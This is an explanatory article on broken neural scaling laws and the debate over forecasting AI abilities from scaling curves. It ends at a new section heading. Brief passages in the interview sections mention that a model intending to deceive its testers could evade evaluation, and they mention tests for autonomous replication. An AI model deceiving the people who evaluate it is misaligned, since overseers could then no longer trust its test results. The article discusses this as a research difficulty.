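# Broken neural scaling laws and the extrapolation of scaling curves to forecast AI capabilities

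## Scaling curves and the case for extrapolating them, up to mid-2022

A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) is a formula for the curve that relates an AI model's performance to its scale. Scale can mean the amount of computation used in training, the amount of training data, or the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model). In October 2022, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed the formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* for curves that bend sharply or change direction, which the usual formulas fit badly or cannot fit at all.

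Interest in such curves is mostly financial. Small models are cheap and large ones are very expensive, so a developer who knows how the curve continues can estimate what a large model will do before paying for it. People worried about dangerous abilities would like the same advance notice. By early 2022 researchers could forecast a model's error on its own training objective over enormous ranges of scale. They disagreed about whether they could also forecast what a model would be able to do, and the BNSL came out of that dispute.

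### Power laws and straight lines

A scaling curve plots performance against one of the measures of scale, and a scaling law is a formula for the curve. The most common scaling law is a power law, y = bx^(-c), where x is the scale, y is the error, and b and c are constants estimated from data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log b − c log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −c on a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Extrapolating a curve means predicting performance at scales larger than any used to fit it. For a power law, this amounts to extending the straight line to the right.

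*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measures error by cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the paper fits a loss of (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076. This gives a loss of 4.02 for 1 million parameters and 3.37 for 10 million, a ratio of 0.84. On a power law, every further factor of ten in parameters multiplies the loss by the same ratio, so 100 million parameters should give 2.83 and a billion 2.38. Someone who had measured only the two small models could have calculated the last two figures in advance.

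A small error in the fitted slope has a fairly small effect on the forecast loss, because the slope is so shallow. If the fit gives 0.070 and the true value is 0.076, the forecast is off by about 4% after a thousandfold increase in model size. But that error matters more than it seems, since at this slope a 4% better loss takes a model about 1.7 times as large.

Loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty. Many fits therefore add a constant for the minimum loss, and only the loss above that minimum follows a straight line on a log-log plot. Fitting a power law does not guarantee that the slope will stay the same beyond the fitted range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats the power law as a local empirical model because slopes differ from one experimental regime to another.

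### From digit recognisers to language models

Researchers were extrapolating learning curves long before large language models. At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to choose among image classifiers without training every candidate on the full database. The classifier that does best on a small sample may not do best on the full database, because the curves can cross. They modelled test error as falling and training error as rising towards the same floor as the training set grows, both as power laws. If the two approach the floor at the same rate, their difference is a pure power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes and can be fitted without knowing the floor beforehand.

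They tried this on one task, reading handwritten digits, with a new network. From three measurements on training sets of up to 12,000 digits, they extrapolated by a factor of five and predicted that its error at 60,000 would be less than half that of the older network. The prediction justified three weeks of training, and the measured error agreed well with it. Caballero and colleagues, who date the paper to 1994, believe it was the first to model a multilayer network's performance this way.

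Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu extended the evidence to machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on subsets of each dataset, each about twice the size of the last, using roughly 50 years of processor time. Error fell as a power law in all four domains. The exponents were between −0.07 and −0.35, but most existing theory predicted −0.5 or −1, so researchers had to measure the slope of the error curve on a log-log plot. Better architectures lowered the error without making that slope steeper.

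Hestness and colleagues also described the curve on either side of the straight line. With very little data, a model does about as well as guessing, and the curve is flat. With enough data, the curve levels off again at an error that more data can't reduce. The straight line is therefore only the middle of a longer curve, and anyone extrapolating it has to assume that all the points, including the one being predicted, fall in that middle part.

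Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did the same for language models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other factors were not limiting performance. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, but noted that it must flatten eventually. They also concluded from the fits that as the compute budget C grows, model size should grow as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this conclusion to the building of very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

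### Predictable loss, unpredictable tasks

The Kaplan curves show only upstream performance, meaning performance on the training objective, cross-entropy loss. Users mostly care about downstream performance, such as whether the model can translate, add, write working programs or pass an exam.

A smooth upstream curve does not guarantee a smooth downstream one, because the loss is an average over everything in the text. Three-digit sums are a tiny share of what a language model reads, so the model could go from failing nearly all of them to solving most of them while the average hardly moved. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

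"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", published by the AI company Anthropic in February 2022, has as its central thesis that loss improves predictably with scale, but the specific abilities of larger models "can't be predicted ahead of time". The predictable improvement in loss, which loosely tracks average task performance, encourages investment in larger models. The paper's best-known example is GPT-3's arithmetic. On three-digit addition, every version below 6 billion parameters was right less than 1% of the time, while accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored below 30% on a multiple-choice exam (chance is 25%) at every size under 6 billion parameters, and reached 60% at 280 billion.

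A straight line is the wrong shape for the addition curve. Fitted to the small models, it predicts roughly zero accuracy at 175 billion parameters and so misses the ability. Drawn through the next two points, taking accuracy as 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion, it predicts an impossible accuracy of several thousand percent. These failures don't show whether another shape would have done better.

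Ganguli and colleagues thought performance on some tasks could be extrapolated. They asked language models of increasing size to guess how people would rate films. The error shrank smoothly, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, compared with 0.82 for the best specialised system. Extending the trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, and concluded that such a model was unlikely to be built in the next several years. This is the kind of use developers want for downstream extrapolation, since it gave them a reason not to spend the money. But it is hard to know beforehand whether performance on a task will improve smoothly, as it did for film ratings, or abruptly, as it did for addition.

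That June, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named the jumps "emergent abilities" and defined an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". The paper collected dozens of cases from published results, some of which concerned techniques rather than tasks. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate reasoning beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse.

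One of their cases shows how a flat curve can mislead experts. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full 175 billion parameters. OpenAI suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

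Wei and colleagues inferred from their definition that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". For simple extrapolation this is nearly true by definition, because if accuracy is at chance for every small model, extending the accuracy curve gives chance. A formula that allows for a bend, or a more sensitive measurement, might still make a forecast possible. Wei and colleagues found that on six such tasks the loss was already improving while accuracy was still flat, which became central to the later argument over metrics, but they added that this did not let them predict where the jump would come. Both papers identified jumps in models that already existed. Neither fitted a more flexible curve to the small models and checked it against the large ones, so the stronger claim that the jumps could not be predicted by any method was still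 untested.

### Caballero's first interview

In spring 2022, Ethan Caballero was a master's student at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and an organiser of the first workshop on neural scaling laws. He gave his view that spring in *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, an interview on the podcast The Inside View. The interview took place shortly after DALL-E 2, Chinchilla and PaLM appeared, and before the paper by Wei and colleagues. The claims of unpredictability he objected to were Anthropic's.

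He drew much the same distinction between upstream and downstream performance. Upstream loss was just the first thing people had learned to predict, he said, and "we don't really care about upstream that much". Scaling laws were supposed to let researchers run small experiments and calculate the results of large ones, but this had worked mostly for loss. That mattered for university researchers, who kept publishing methods that helped on a small budget without checking whether they still helped at scale.

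Caballero's main argument was that for work on either capabilities or alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) to stand the test of time, "you need really good downstream scaling prediction". If someone finds a method that stops a model from getting worse in some respect as it grows, they need the functional form of the downstream curve (the type of equation it follows) to know whether the method will still work at a trillion parameters. The host objected that such equations might speed up dangerous progress, and that someone like Jared Kaplan would find them anyway. Caballero replied that alignment could not advance without them either. He was also not sure that others would find them, since Anthropic had looked into it and declared downstream scaling unpredictable. He said "nah, I don't believe" in response to Anthropic's conclusion.

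He offered no fitted curve in support, and another part of the interview gives some reason to doubt his confidence. The researcher Dan Hendrycks had extrapolated scores on a mathematics benchmark and found that mathematics scaled worse than other subjects. Caballero said he was surprised when OpenAI then produced results on olympiad problems sooner than these downstream extrapolations had implied.

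He described alignment in terms of scaling curves. He first called all of it "inverse scaling problems", meaning cases where larger models do worse, and then widened this to anything that does not improve monotonically, or without reversing, as compute, data and parameters increase. Toxicity was one example. Interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings, was a more speculative one. He thought that models had so far become easier to interpret with scale because their concepts made more sense, but that a superintelligent model might use concepts humans cannot understand, just as dogs cannot understand calculus. A power law goes in only one direction, so it cannot describe a curve that improves and later worsens. If interpretability does eventually worsen, extrapolating from the earlier improvement would give false reassurance.

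He credited Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt with raising a harder problem, which he did not claim to have solved. If a model intends to deceive the people testing it, it is unclear what test would detect this, and without test scores there is no curve to extrapolate. He conceded that calling alignment a downstream scaling problem "assumes you have the downstream test". He mentioned the suggestion that better interpretability might expose deception by examining the model's internals, and he expected deceptive AI to be "really hard".

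The host also asked Caballero when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Caballero defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. His median was 2040, and he put a 10% chance on about 2035. He said these dates depended "mostly" on compute; he did not get them by extending a curve of capabilities. He thought AGI would have to learn from video as well as text, with YouTube as the obvious source, and video scaled much worse than text. DeepMind's Chinchilla results implied that data should grow in step with model size, so text would run short earlier than people had expected, while video was limited by compute. He could not see hardware getting far enough along the scaling curve for YouTube video in under five years, but thought it might in ten.

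Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast estimated compute by multiplying computation per dollar by willingness to spend. Caballero thought the speed of the fastest single supercomputer mattered more, because the parts of one enormous model have to exchange data quickly during training. His judgements were considered, but they were about inputs rather than performance. When the host asked what the scaling exponent for video might be, he gave no figure and instead described a different regularity, that the best model size grows with compute at the same rate for every kind of data. He said everyone needed an equation for downstream performance, which was still missing that spring. In October he and three co-authors published a candidate.

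## The broken power law of October 2022 and its test results

The formula that Caballero proposed with Kshitij Gupta, Irina Rish and David Krueger joins several power laws end to end into one smooth curve. A break is the transition between two nearly straight segments of that curve on a log-log plot. Caballero and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2023, after shorter workshop versions in 2022. In full, the formula is

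y = a + b x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))^(−c1 f1) × … × (1 + (x/dn)^(1/fn))^(−cn fn)

Here y is any measure of performance, upstream or downstream, and x is a single measure of scale. A successor, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), lets several quantities vary at once. The number of breaks is n. When n = 0, the formula reduces to a + bx^(−c0), the power law with a floor that Cortes and colleagues fitted to handwritten digits.

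The constant a is the level that y approaches as x grows without limit. The constant b moves the curve up or down on a log-log plot, and c0 is the steepness of the first segment. If the smallest models perform at chance, the first segment is flat, so c0 is zero and b is the chance score minus a. Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six and a curve with two has nine. For each break, d is its position on the x-axis, c is the change in steepness there, and f is the sharpness, with a smaller f giving a more abrupt bend. The curve falls faster after the break if c is positive and more slowly if c is negative, and a negative c turns the curve upward if its magnitude is large enough to outweigh the earlier slope.

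### Why the curve is nearly straight between breaks

Taking logarithms of a one-break curve with a = 0 gives

log y = log b − c0 log x − c1 f log(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))

Well below the break, (x/d)^(1/f) is close to zero, so the last term vanishes and leaves a straight line of slope −c0. Well above the break, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible and the last term becomes c1(log x − log d). The sharpness f cancels out, and the line has slope −(c0 + c1). So f affects the curve only near the break. With f = 0.1 the bend runs from roughly 0.6d to 1.6d, while with f = 1 it runs from about d/100 to 100d. If a is not zero, the straight segments appear in a plot of y − a.

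The table uses b = 1, c0 = 0.1, c1 = 0.9 and d = 1,000. It compares the first power law alone with the full curve at two settings of f.

| x | First power law alone | Full curve, f = 0.1 | Full curve, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.579 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.471 | 0.269 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Someone who extended the first segment to x = 10,000 would forecast an error of 0.398, about eight times the true 0.050. At x = 100, the curve with f = 0.1 agrees with the first power law to ten decimal places, whereas the curve with f = 1 is already 8% lower. Results from models far smaller than the scale of the break can therefore reveal a gradual break, but they hardly reveal a sharp one. This limit affected the attempt in "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" to forecast four-digit addition.

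Caballero and colleagues credit the idea for the curve's shape to astrophysicists, who commonly use smoothly broken power laws, and cite a 2017 paper in *Nature* on a break in the energy spectrum of cosmic-ray electrons and positrons.

A more similar equation had appeared in AI research the year before. For *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on English text and then fine-tuned them on small amounts of Python code. They measured how much extra Python the English training was worth, and substituted that amount for the dataset size in the loss formula of Kaplan and colleagues. The result is a sum of two powers of the parameter count, all raised to another power. Whichever term is larger sets the slope, so the curve has two straight parts and a bend where the terms are equal. Past the bend, a model with too little Python data still improves as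 it grows, but more slowly. Adding a constant turns this equation into a one-break BNSL. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge the equation, but note that Hernandez and colleagues mentioned it in passing, did not fit it to data, and considered a break only in model size.

### Shapes the older forms rule out

*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) had recently compared three existing formulas and added a fourth. In the table, g and h are further constants to fit, and y0 is the error from random guessing.

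| Form | Equation | Can inflect on linear axes | Can reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = bx^(−c) | No | No |
| M2 | y = a + bx^(−c) | No | No |
| M3 | y = b(1/x + g)^c | No | No |
| M4 | (y − a)/(y0 − y)^h = bx^(−c) | Yes | No |
| BNSL | as above | Yes | Yes |

The slope of M1 is −bcx^(−c−1), which is negative everywhere because b, c and x are all positive, so the curve can never turn upward. The second derivative, bc(c+1)x^(−c−2), is positive everywhere, so the slope keeps getting shallower as x grows. M1 therefore has no inflection point, since the second derivative would have to change sign there. M2 only adds a constant, which changes neither derivative, and M3's derivatives have the same signs as M1's, so neither of those curves can turn upward or have an inflection point.

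This is a serious limitation for abrupt gains, such as GPT-3's at adding numbers, because their error curves have to get steeper before they get shallower. The worked curve with f = 0.1 does this, falling about twice as fast per unit of x at x = 1,500 as at x = 500.

M4 can also follow such an S-shape, because the left-hand side of its equation keeps the curve near y0 at small scale. But the curve cannot reverse direction. Solving the equation for x gives exactly one x for each y, while a curve that falls and then rises has the same y at two different values of x.

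### Fitting the constants

Caballero and colleagues fit the curve in two steps with the Python library SciPy. A grid search tries many combinations of constants and keeps the one with the smallest squared difference between the logarithms of the observed and predicted values. A least-squares routine then refines that combination. For numerical stability, they compare log(y + 1) instead of log y. When y is well below 1, this is close to comparing absolute differences, although the benchmark's scores are based on relative ones.

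"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" suggests choosing the number of breaks by setting aside the last few points available for fitting, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the smaller-scale points, and keeping the number that best predicts the points set aside. One can choose where to crop the data in the same way. If a curve has a very sharp break early on and a gentle one later, the points before the sharp break are often useless for extrapolation, and one can drop them and fit a single break. But dropping early points doesn't always work. In one of the paper's examples, on distillation (training one model to imitate another), only one fitted point is beyond the last break. One point can't determine a slope, so the fit also needs the earlier points.

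*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted one-break curves to the loss during language-model training and reported "severe instability" in the fits when the data were noisy. To fix this, it set *a* to zero, fitted on log-log axes, and replaced the grid search with estimated starting values.

### The benchmark

A good fit to the available points does not guarantee a good forecast. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed this with an image model whose error they recorded at training sizes of up to 500 million examples. M2 curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted those points almost equally well. An exponent of −0.24 fitted best, but −0.40 gave the most accurate predictions beyond a billion examples. They therefore argued for judging a scaling law by its prediction error at larger scales than those used to fit it, and released a benchmark for doing so.

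The benchmark has 72 vision tasks and 20 language tasks. In the vision tasks, six image models pre-trained on growing amounts of data learn to classify images from four datasets, given 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. The language tasks cover five translation models, five language models and ten tests from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The score is the root mean squared log error (RMSLE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed values. An RMSLE of 0.01 means the forecast is off by about 1%. Each formula is fitted to the points with x up to half its largest value and tested on the rest, so the benchmark tests extrapolation by at most a factor of two.

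Caballero and colleagues took the errors of M1 to M4 from the benchmark's creators and added those of BNSL. BNSL extrapolated best on 50 of the 72 vision tasks (69.44%), followed by M4 with 10 (13.89%). On language, BNSL was best on 75% of the tasks, and M1 and M3 were each best on 10%.

BNSL won some tasks and lost others by large margins. On ImageNet, a standard image dataset, with ten examples per class and the larger residual network, its error was 0.007, compared with 0.031 for M4. Two MLP-Mixer image models account for six tasks on Caltech101, another image dataset. On five of those six, BNSL's error was between 0.15 and 0.21, worse than that of M1, the plain power law. On the BIG-Bench test of converting units with one example in the prompt, its error was 0.0107, about seven times that of M3. After inspecting the plots, the authors thought the poor forecasts on Caltech101 and BIG-Bench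 came from data that ended near or before a break, with too few points for the fitting routine to tell a real break from noise.

Win rates don't measure the size of the typical gain. In a workshop version, Caballero and colleagues reported an average error 0.86 times that of the previous best method. In the abstract of another 2022 version, they described the extrapolations as "often" an order of magnitude more accurate. Both can be true, because when a few errors of 0.2 dominate the average, cutting another error from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly changes it. For someone relying on a forecast for a new task, the 14% reduction in average error is the more useful figure.

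Even that advantage depends on who does the fitting. In the full paper, the average error over the 72 vision tasks is about 0.032 for BNSL and 0.042 for M4. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and again found 0.042 for M4, but 0.041 for BNSL. On 192 curves from a newer collection of language-model training runs, it found an error of 0.100 for BNSL, the worst of the five formulas, against 0.073 for M1 and 0.041 for M4. Lee and colleagues were introducing a competing method, a neural network that learns to extrapolate from synthetic curves, and they may have put less effort into fitting BNSL than its inventors did. But if BNSL works well only when its inventors fit it, it is less useful for planning than the 2022 win rates suggest.

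### Double descent

BNSL has a clearer advantage on curves that change direction. In double descent, the error on new data falls as a model grows, then rises, then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes the first fall and the rise as the classical pattern, in which the model picks up useful structure in the data and then begins to overfit, also learning accidental patterns in its training examples. Once the model is large enough, many different settings of its parameters fit the training data perfectly. Still larger models can fit the data equally well with a solution that is more compressible, or in effect simpler, and the error on new data falls again.

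A BNSL needs two breaks to fit this shape, first one with a negative c that turns the curve upward, then one with a positive c that turns it down again. Caballero and colleagues fitted such a curve to translation models of increasing width and extrapolated it accurately. In the later test by Lee and colleagues on 16 double-descent curves, BNSL had an error of 0.047, about half of M4's 0.091.

But the data must already show the turn. If the last fitted points are rising, BNSL extends the rise forever, although double-descent curves eventually fall again. If the data contain only the first fall, Lee and colleagues see no way for any method to infer the later rise.

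### GPT-3, GPT-4 and longer extrapolations

A factor of two is a modest test for a method meant to forecast much larger models, but Caballero and colleagues also report longer extrapolations. In some, they fitted the curve to the published scores of OpenAI's seven smaller GPT-3 models and predicted those of the eighth and largest, which has more than ten times as many parameters as the next largest. The forecasts were accurate on the tasks they show, but they chose those tasks as examples where seven points were enough. On many others, they explain, scores vary so much between seeds (training runs that differ only in their random starting point) that an accurate forecast would need considerably more points. Fitting six constants to seven points also leaves almost no data for checking the fit.

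The longest extrapolation by Caballero and colleagues, in an appendix, covers a factor of more than 100,000 in training compute. It uses data from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plots the performance of GPT-4 and much smaller models. A curve fitted only to the smaller models passes close to the GPT-4 point. The measure is bits per word on OpenAI's internal code, which is cross-entropy loss in other units. Caballero and colleagues call this downstream performance because OpenAI had kept the code out of the training data. But it measures text prediction, where simple power laws already worked over long ranges, so the result is weak evidence about exam scores or arithmetic. The test also has only one held-out point.

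### The overfitting objection

The formula may be too flexible. A commenter on *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a forum post about a later interview, called it "overparameterized without causal justification". Each break adds three constants, and the analyst also chooses the number of breaks and where to crop the data. Caballero and colleagues concede that a BNSL with enough segments can fit any smooth curve in one variable. A close fit to known data is therefore no evidence for the formula.

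"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" addresses the concern about overfitting by judging BNSL on extrapolation. Every plot in the paper includes held-out points at larger scale, and the paper finds that few breaks are usually enough. Extrapolation is the right kind of test because a curve fitted to noise will usually go wrong soon after the data end. On most of the benchmark, BNSL did not.

The reply is much weaker for the dozens of other plots, which range from robotics to board games. Nearly all of them show BNSL alone, with no simpler formula for comparison. One plots a language model's score against the length of its input and has only four points. At least one point is held out, so unless some constants were fixed beforehand, a one-break curve would have six constants to fit to at most three points, and many different curves would pass through those points. In one case that does include a comparison,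 fine-tuned image models on ImageNet, BNSL had an error of 0.0054 and M3 had 0.0057, a gap much smaller than the stated uncertainty.

Later work gives some support to both sides. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) examined neural networks that predict the optical properties of materials. Error followed a plain power law in the amount of data when the model's size suited the dataset, but breaks appeared when the model was far larger. Because the breaks depended on this mismatch, they are unlikely to be mere artefacts of a flexible formula. By contrast, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, considered four formulas for the prediction error of robot models, including a one-break BNSL, but based their main result on a formula with four constants. Its slope on a log-log plot changes steadily with compute, so it can bend without a break.

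The choice of data also limits what the held-out points can establish. Unless "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" states otherwise, each of its plots covers the region around a single break, and the fitted points already reach that region. The formula is therefore fitted to at least part of the bend, and mostly has to predict how the next segment continues. Success at this is useful to a developer whose models have already begun to improve on a task, but it is not evidence that the formula can predict a break when all the fitted points lie far below it.

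## Sharp breaks and the dispute over predicting new abilities, late 2022 to 2023

Caballero and colleagues also tested how close to a break the fitted points must be for a BNSL to extrapolate past it. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3, to add four-digit numbers. It had one layer and roughly 200,000 parameters. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 runs with different random seeds at each size. Each run took less than two hours on one GPU, so a single point on the curve could take around 2,000 GPU-hours.

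The curve has a sharp break at about 415 examples, where a much steeper power law begins. A BNSL extrapolated the rest of the curve accurately, but only when the fitted points included some from training sets of at least 720 examples, more than 70% past the break. Since the largest training set had 1,008 examples, these accurate forecasts extended to at most 1.4 times the largest training set size used in the fit.

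Noise explains part of the gap between 415 and 720, because even an average of 1,000 seeds is not exact. To simulate averaging infinitely many seeds, Caballero and colleagues generated noise-free points from the BNSL for addition and tried to recover the curve from them. They still needed points up to about 415, almost exactly at the break.

"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" describes three limits that sharp breaks place on extrapolation. If a break is sharp enough, perfect extrapolation requires fitted data that reach a certain scale, however many seeds are averaged. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the data, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it. Points well before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what follows it, so the paper's fitting procedure allows for dropping them.

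### Why more seeds do not help

The earlier worked curve, which breaks at x = 1,000, shows where the limit comes from. The table lists how far the full curve falls below the first power law.

| x | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Smooth break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 part in 10^21 | 0.9% |
| 100 | about 1 part in 10^11 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.009% | 31% |
| 800 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 46% |

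Suppose that results vary by 10% from one seed to the next. Averaging n runs divides this variation by the square root of n, so 1,000 runs reduce it to about 0.3%. At x = 100, that is precise enough to detect the 8% effect of the smooth break, although it takes several points to tell a bend from a slightly steeper straight line. Detecting the sharp break at the same scale would take about 10^20 runs. Its effect reaches 1% only when x is just over 800.

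The break's effect on the curve is never exactly zero, so someone with exact data who knew the formula was right could calculate the break's position from any stretch of the curve. The limit in the simulation is therefore numerical precision, but no realistic experiment comes close to the precision required.

### The objection on LessWrong

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, soon raised this limit, objecting that the formula might work within known regimes but could not predict when the next break would come. Caballero replied that it could if f was large enough, though the number of seeds needed was "very large". He agreed that it could not if f was small enough.

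His reply is correct, but he concedes the objection for the cases that matter most. Ganguli and colleagues had worried about abilities that arrive suddenly, and a sudden arrival is a sharp break. He also does not address a practical difficulty. If the data show no bend, the forecaster can't tell whether the next break is sharp and close, smooth and far away, or nonexistent, and so doesn't know whether to trust the forecast.

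Caballero and colleagues call any curve with at least one break "emergent", which they say includes practically every plot in their paper. Wei and colleagues used the word more narrowly, requiring the ability to be absent in smaller models. An image classifier whose error starts to fall slightly faster is emergent only in the first sense, so extrapolating its curve does not answer the claim that emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' sense are unpredictable.

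Caballero hoped the method could go beyond these results. In his second interview on The Inside View, he hoped it could predict sudden changes in deception or controllability (how well people can control a model). His interviewer, Michaël Trazzi, was more cautious about large language models. The addition experiment gives some reason for caution, since nobody can train a frontier model a thousand times to average out the noise. The paper acknowledges that collecting enough points can be expensive, so large technology companies might be able to foresee more than universities.

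In another LessWrong comment, Caballero asked whether ARC (the Alignment Research Center, which tested models for dangerous abilities) had tried plotting autonomous replication against training compute. Such a plot would be useful, but it would need a measure on which some failing models do better than others. If it recorded only success or failure, and every model so far had failed, every point would be zero and there would be no basis for extrapolation.

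### Exact answers and partial credit

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that measures showing steady improvement often existed, and that researchers had created the apparent jumps by choosing others. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. The probability of an exact match is then p^10, which is 0.1% when p = 0.5, 3% when p = 0.7 and 35% when p = 0.9. At 0.1%, a test of 100 questions will probably record no correct answers. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from five to three to one.

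The probabilities are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the simple model matched their results with GPT-3. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers were four or five digits long, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact matches, though its accuracy had looked like zero because the original tests were too small.

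They then looked at BIG-Bench, the source of many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, the jumps disappeared for LaMDA, a Google language model. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough measure.

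This is strong evidence that the small models were often improving while their scores stayed flat, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the later scores. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models, and their GPT-3 test did not try to forecast the largest model's scores from those of the smaller ones. Such a forecast would also have to be very precise. If the forecast of p is 2% too high, the forecast of a ten-token exact match is about 22% too high. Users sometimes do need exact matches, as in arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

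A continuous measure doesn't always remove a break, either. In a companion experiment on four-digit addition, Caballero and colleagues plotted cross-entropy loss against the number of training steps, averaging more than 600 seeds at each point, and the curve still had two breaks.

### Jumps that remain

Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists did not think the metric argument fully explained away emergence. A month later, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted scores on 12 tasks against pre-training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

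On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two broad multiple-choice exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. For the exams, Du and colleagues also tried continuous measures. The probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for assigning 25% to each of four options, so the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at identifying the right ones.

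A threshold in loss is useful to forecasters because they can already predict how loss changes with scale. Once some model has crossed the threshold, they can estimate how large the next model must be to cross it too. But they could not have located the threshold from the flat scores at losses above 2.2. The 2.2 figure also depends on the training text and how that text is divided into tokens, so it does not apply to another developer's models. Du and colleagues did not report continuous measures for the word problems.

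*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of multiple-choice exam results to the probability that models place on the incorrect options. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong if its confidence in one wrong answer grows faster.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how results vary between random seeds, which most scaling curves leave out. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while others had failed almost completely. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually.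 But anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump if one run landed in the failing cluster and the run at the next size landed in the successful one. With other seeds, the same experiment gave a nearly smooth curve.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is continuous. Each model really had learned the method or had not, so the argument that all-or-nothing scoring creates apparent jumps does not explain these ones. The results also don't fit the idea that an ability arrives at one particular size. No run succeeded below a minimum size, and the two clusters appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, but most runs did not succeed until the models were larger.

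They found similar clusters in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters. Retraining it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset some of its upper layers at random and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, one of the exams that Du and colleagues used. When the exam made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster scored near zero and the other scored 25% or more. Since random guessing would score 25%, success largely meant learning to answer with one of the options. Learning the format is unlikely to fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, however, because their models improved smoothly from the start on a reading test with a similar format.

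This complicates the use of seed averages in the addition experiment by Caballero and colleagues. Averaging over 1,000 seeds gives a cleaner curve, but if the runs fall into clusters, the average may not match any actual run. A developer trains a frontier model once. If a forecast puts average accuracy at 50%, the model may solve half the problems, or it may have an even chance of solving nearly all or nearly none of them. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell as models grew through certain sizes, only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The successful runs kept improving. A change in a curve's direction may therefore sometimes reflect a change in the odds of success rather than in what a successful model can do.

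The disagreement has outlasted these studies: *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Two forecasts from 2023

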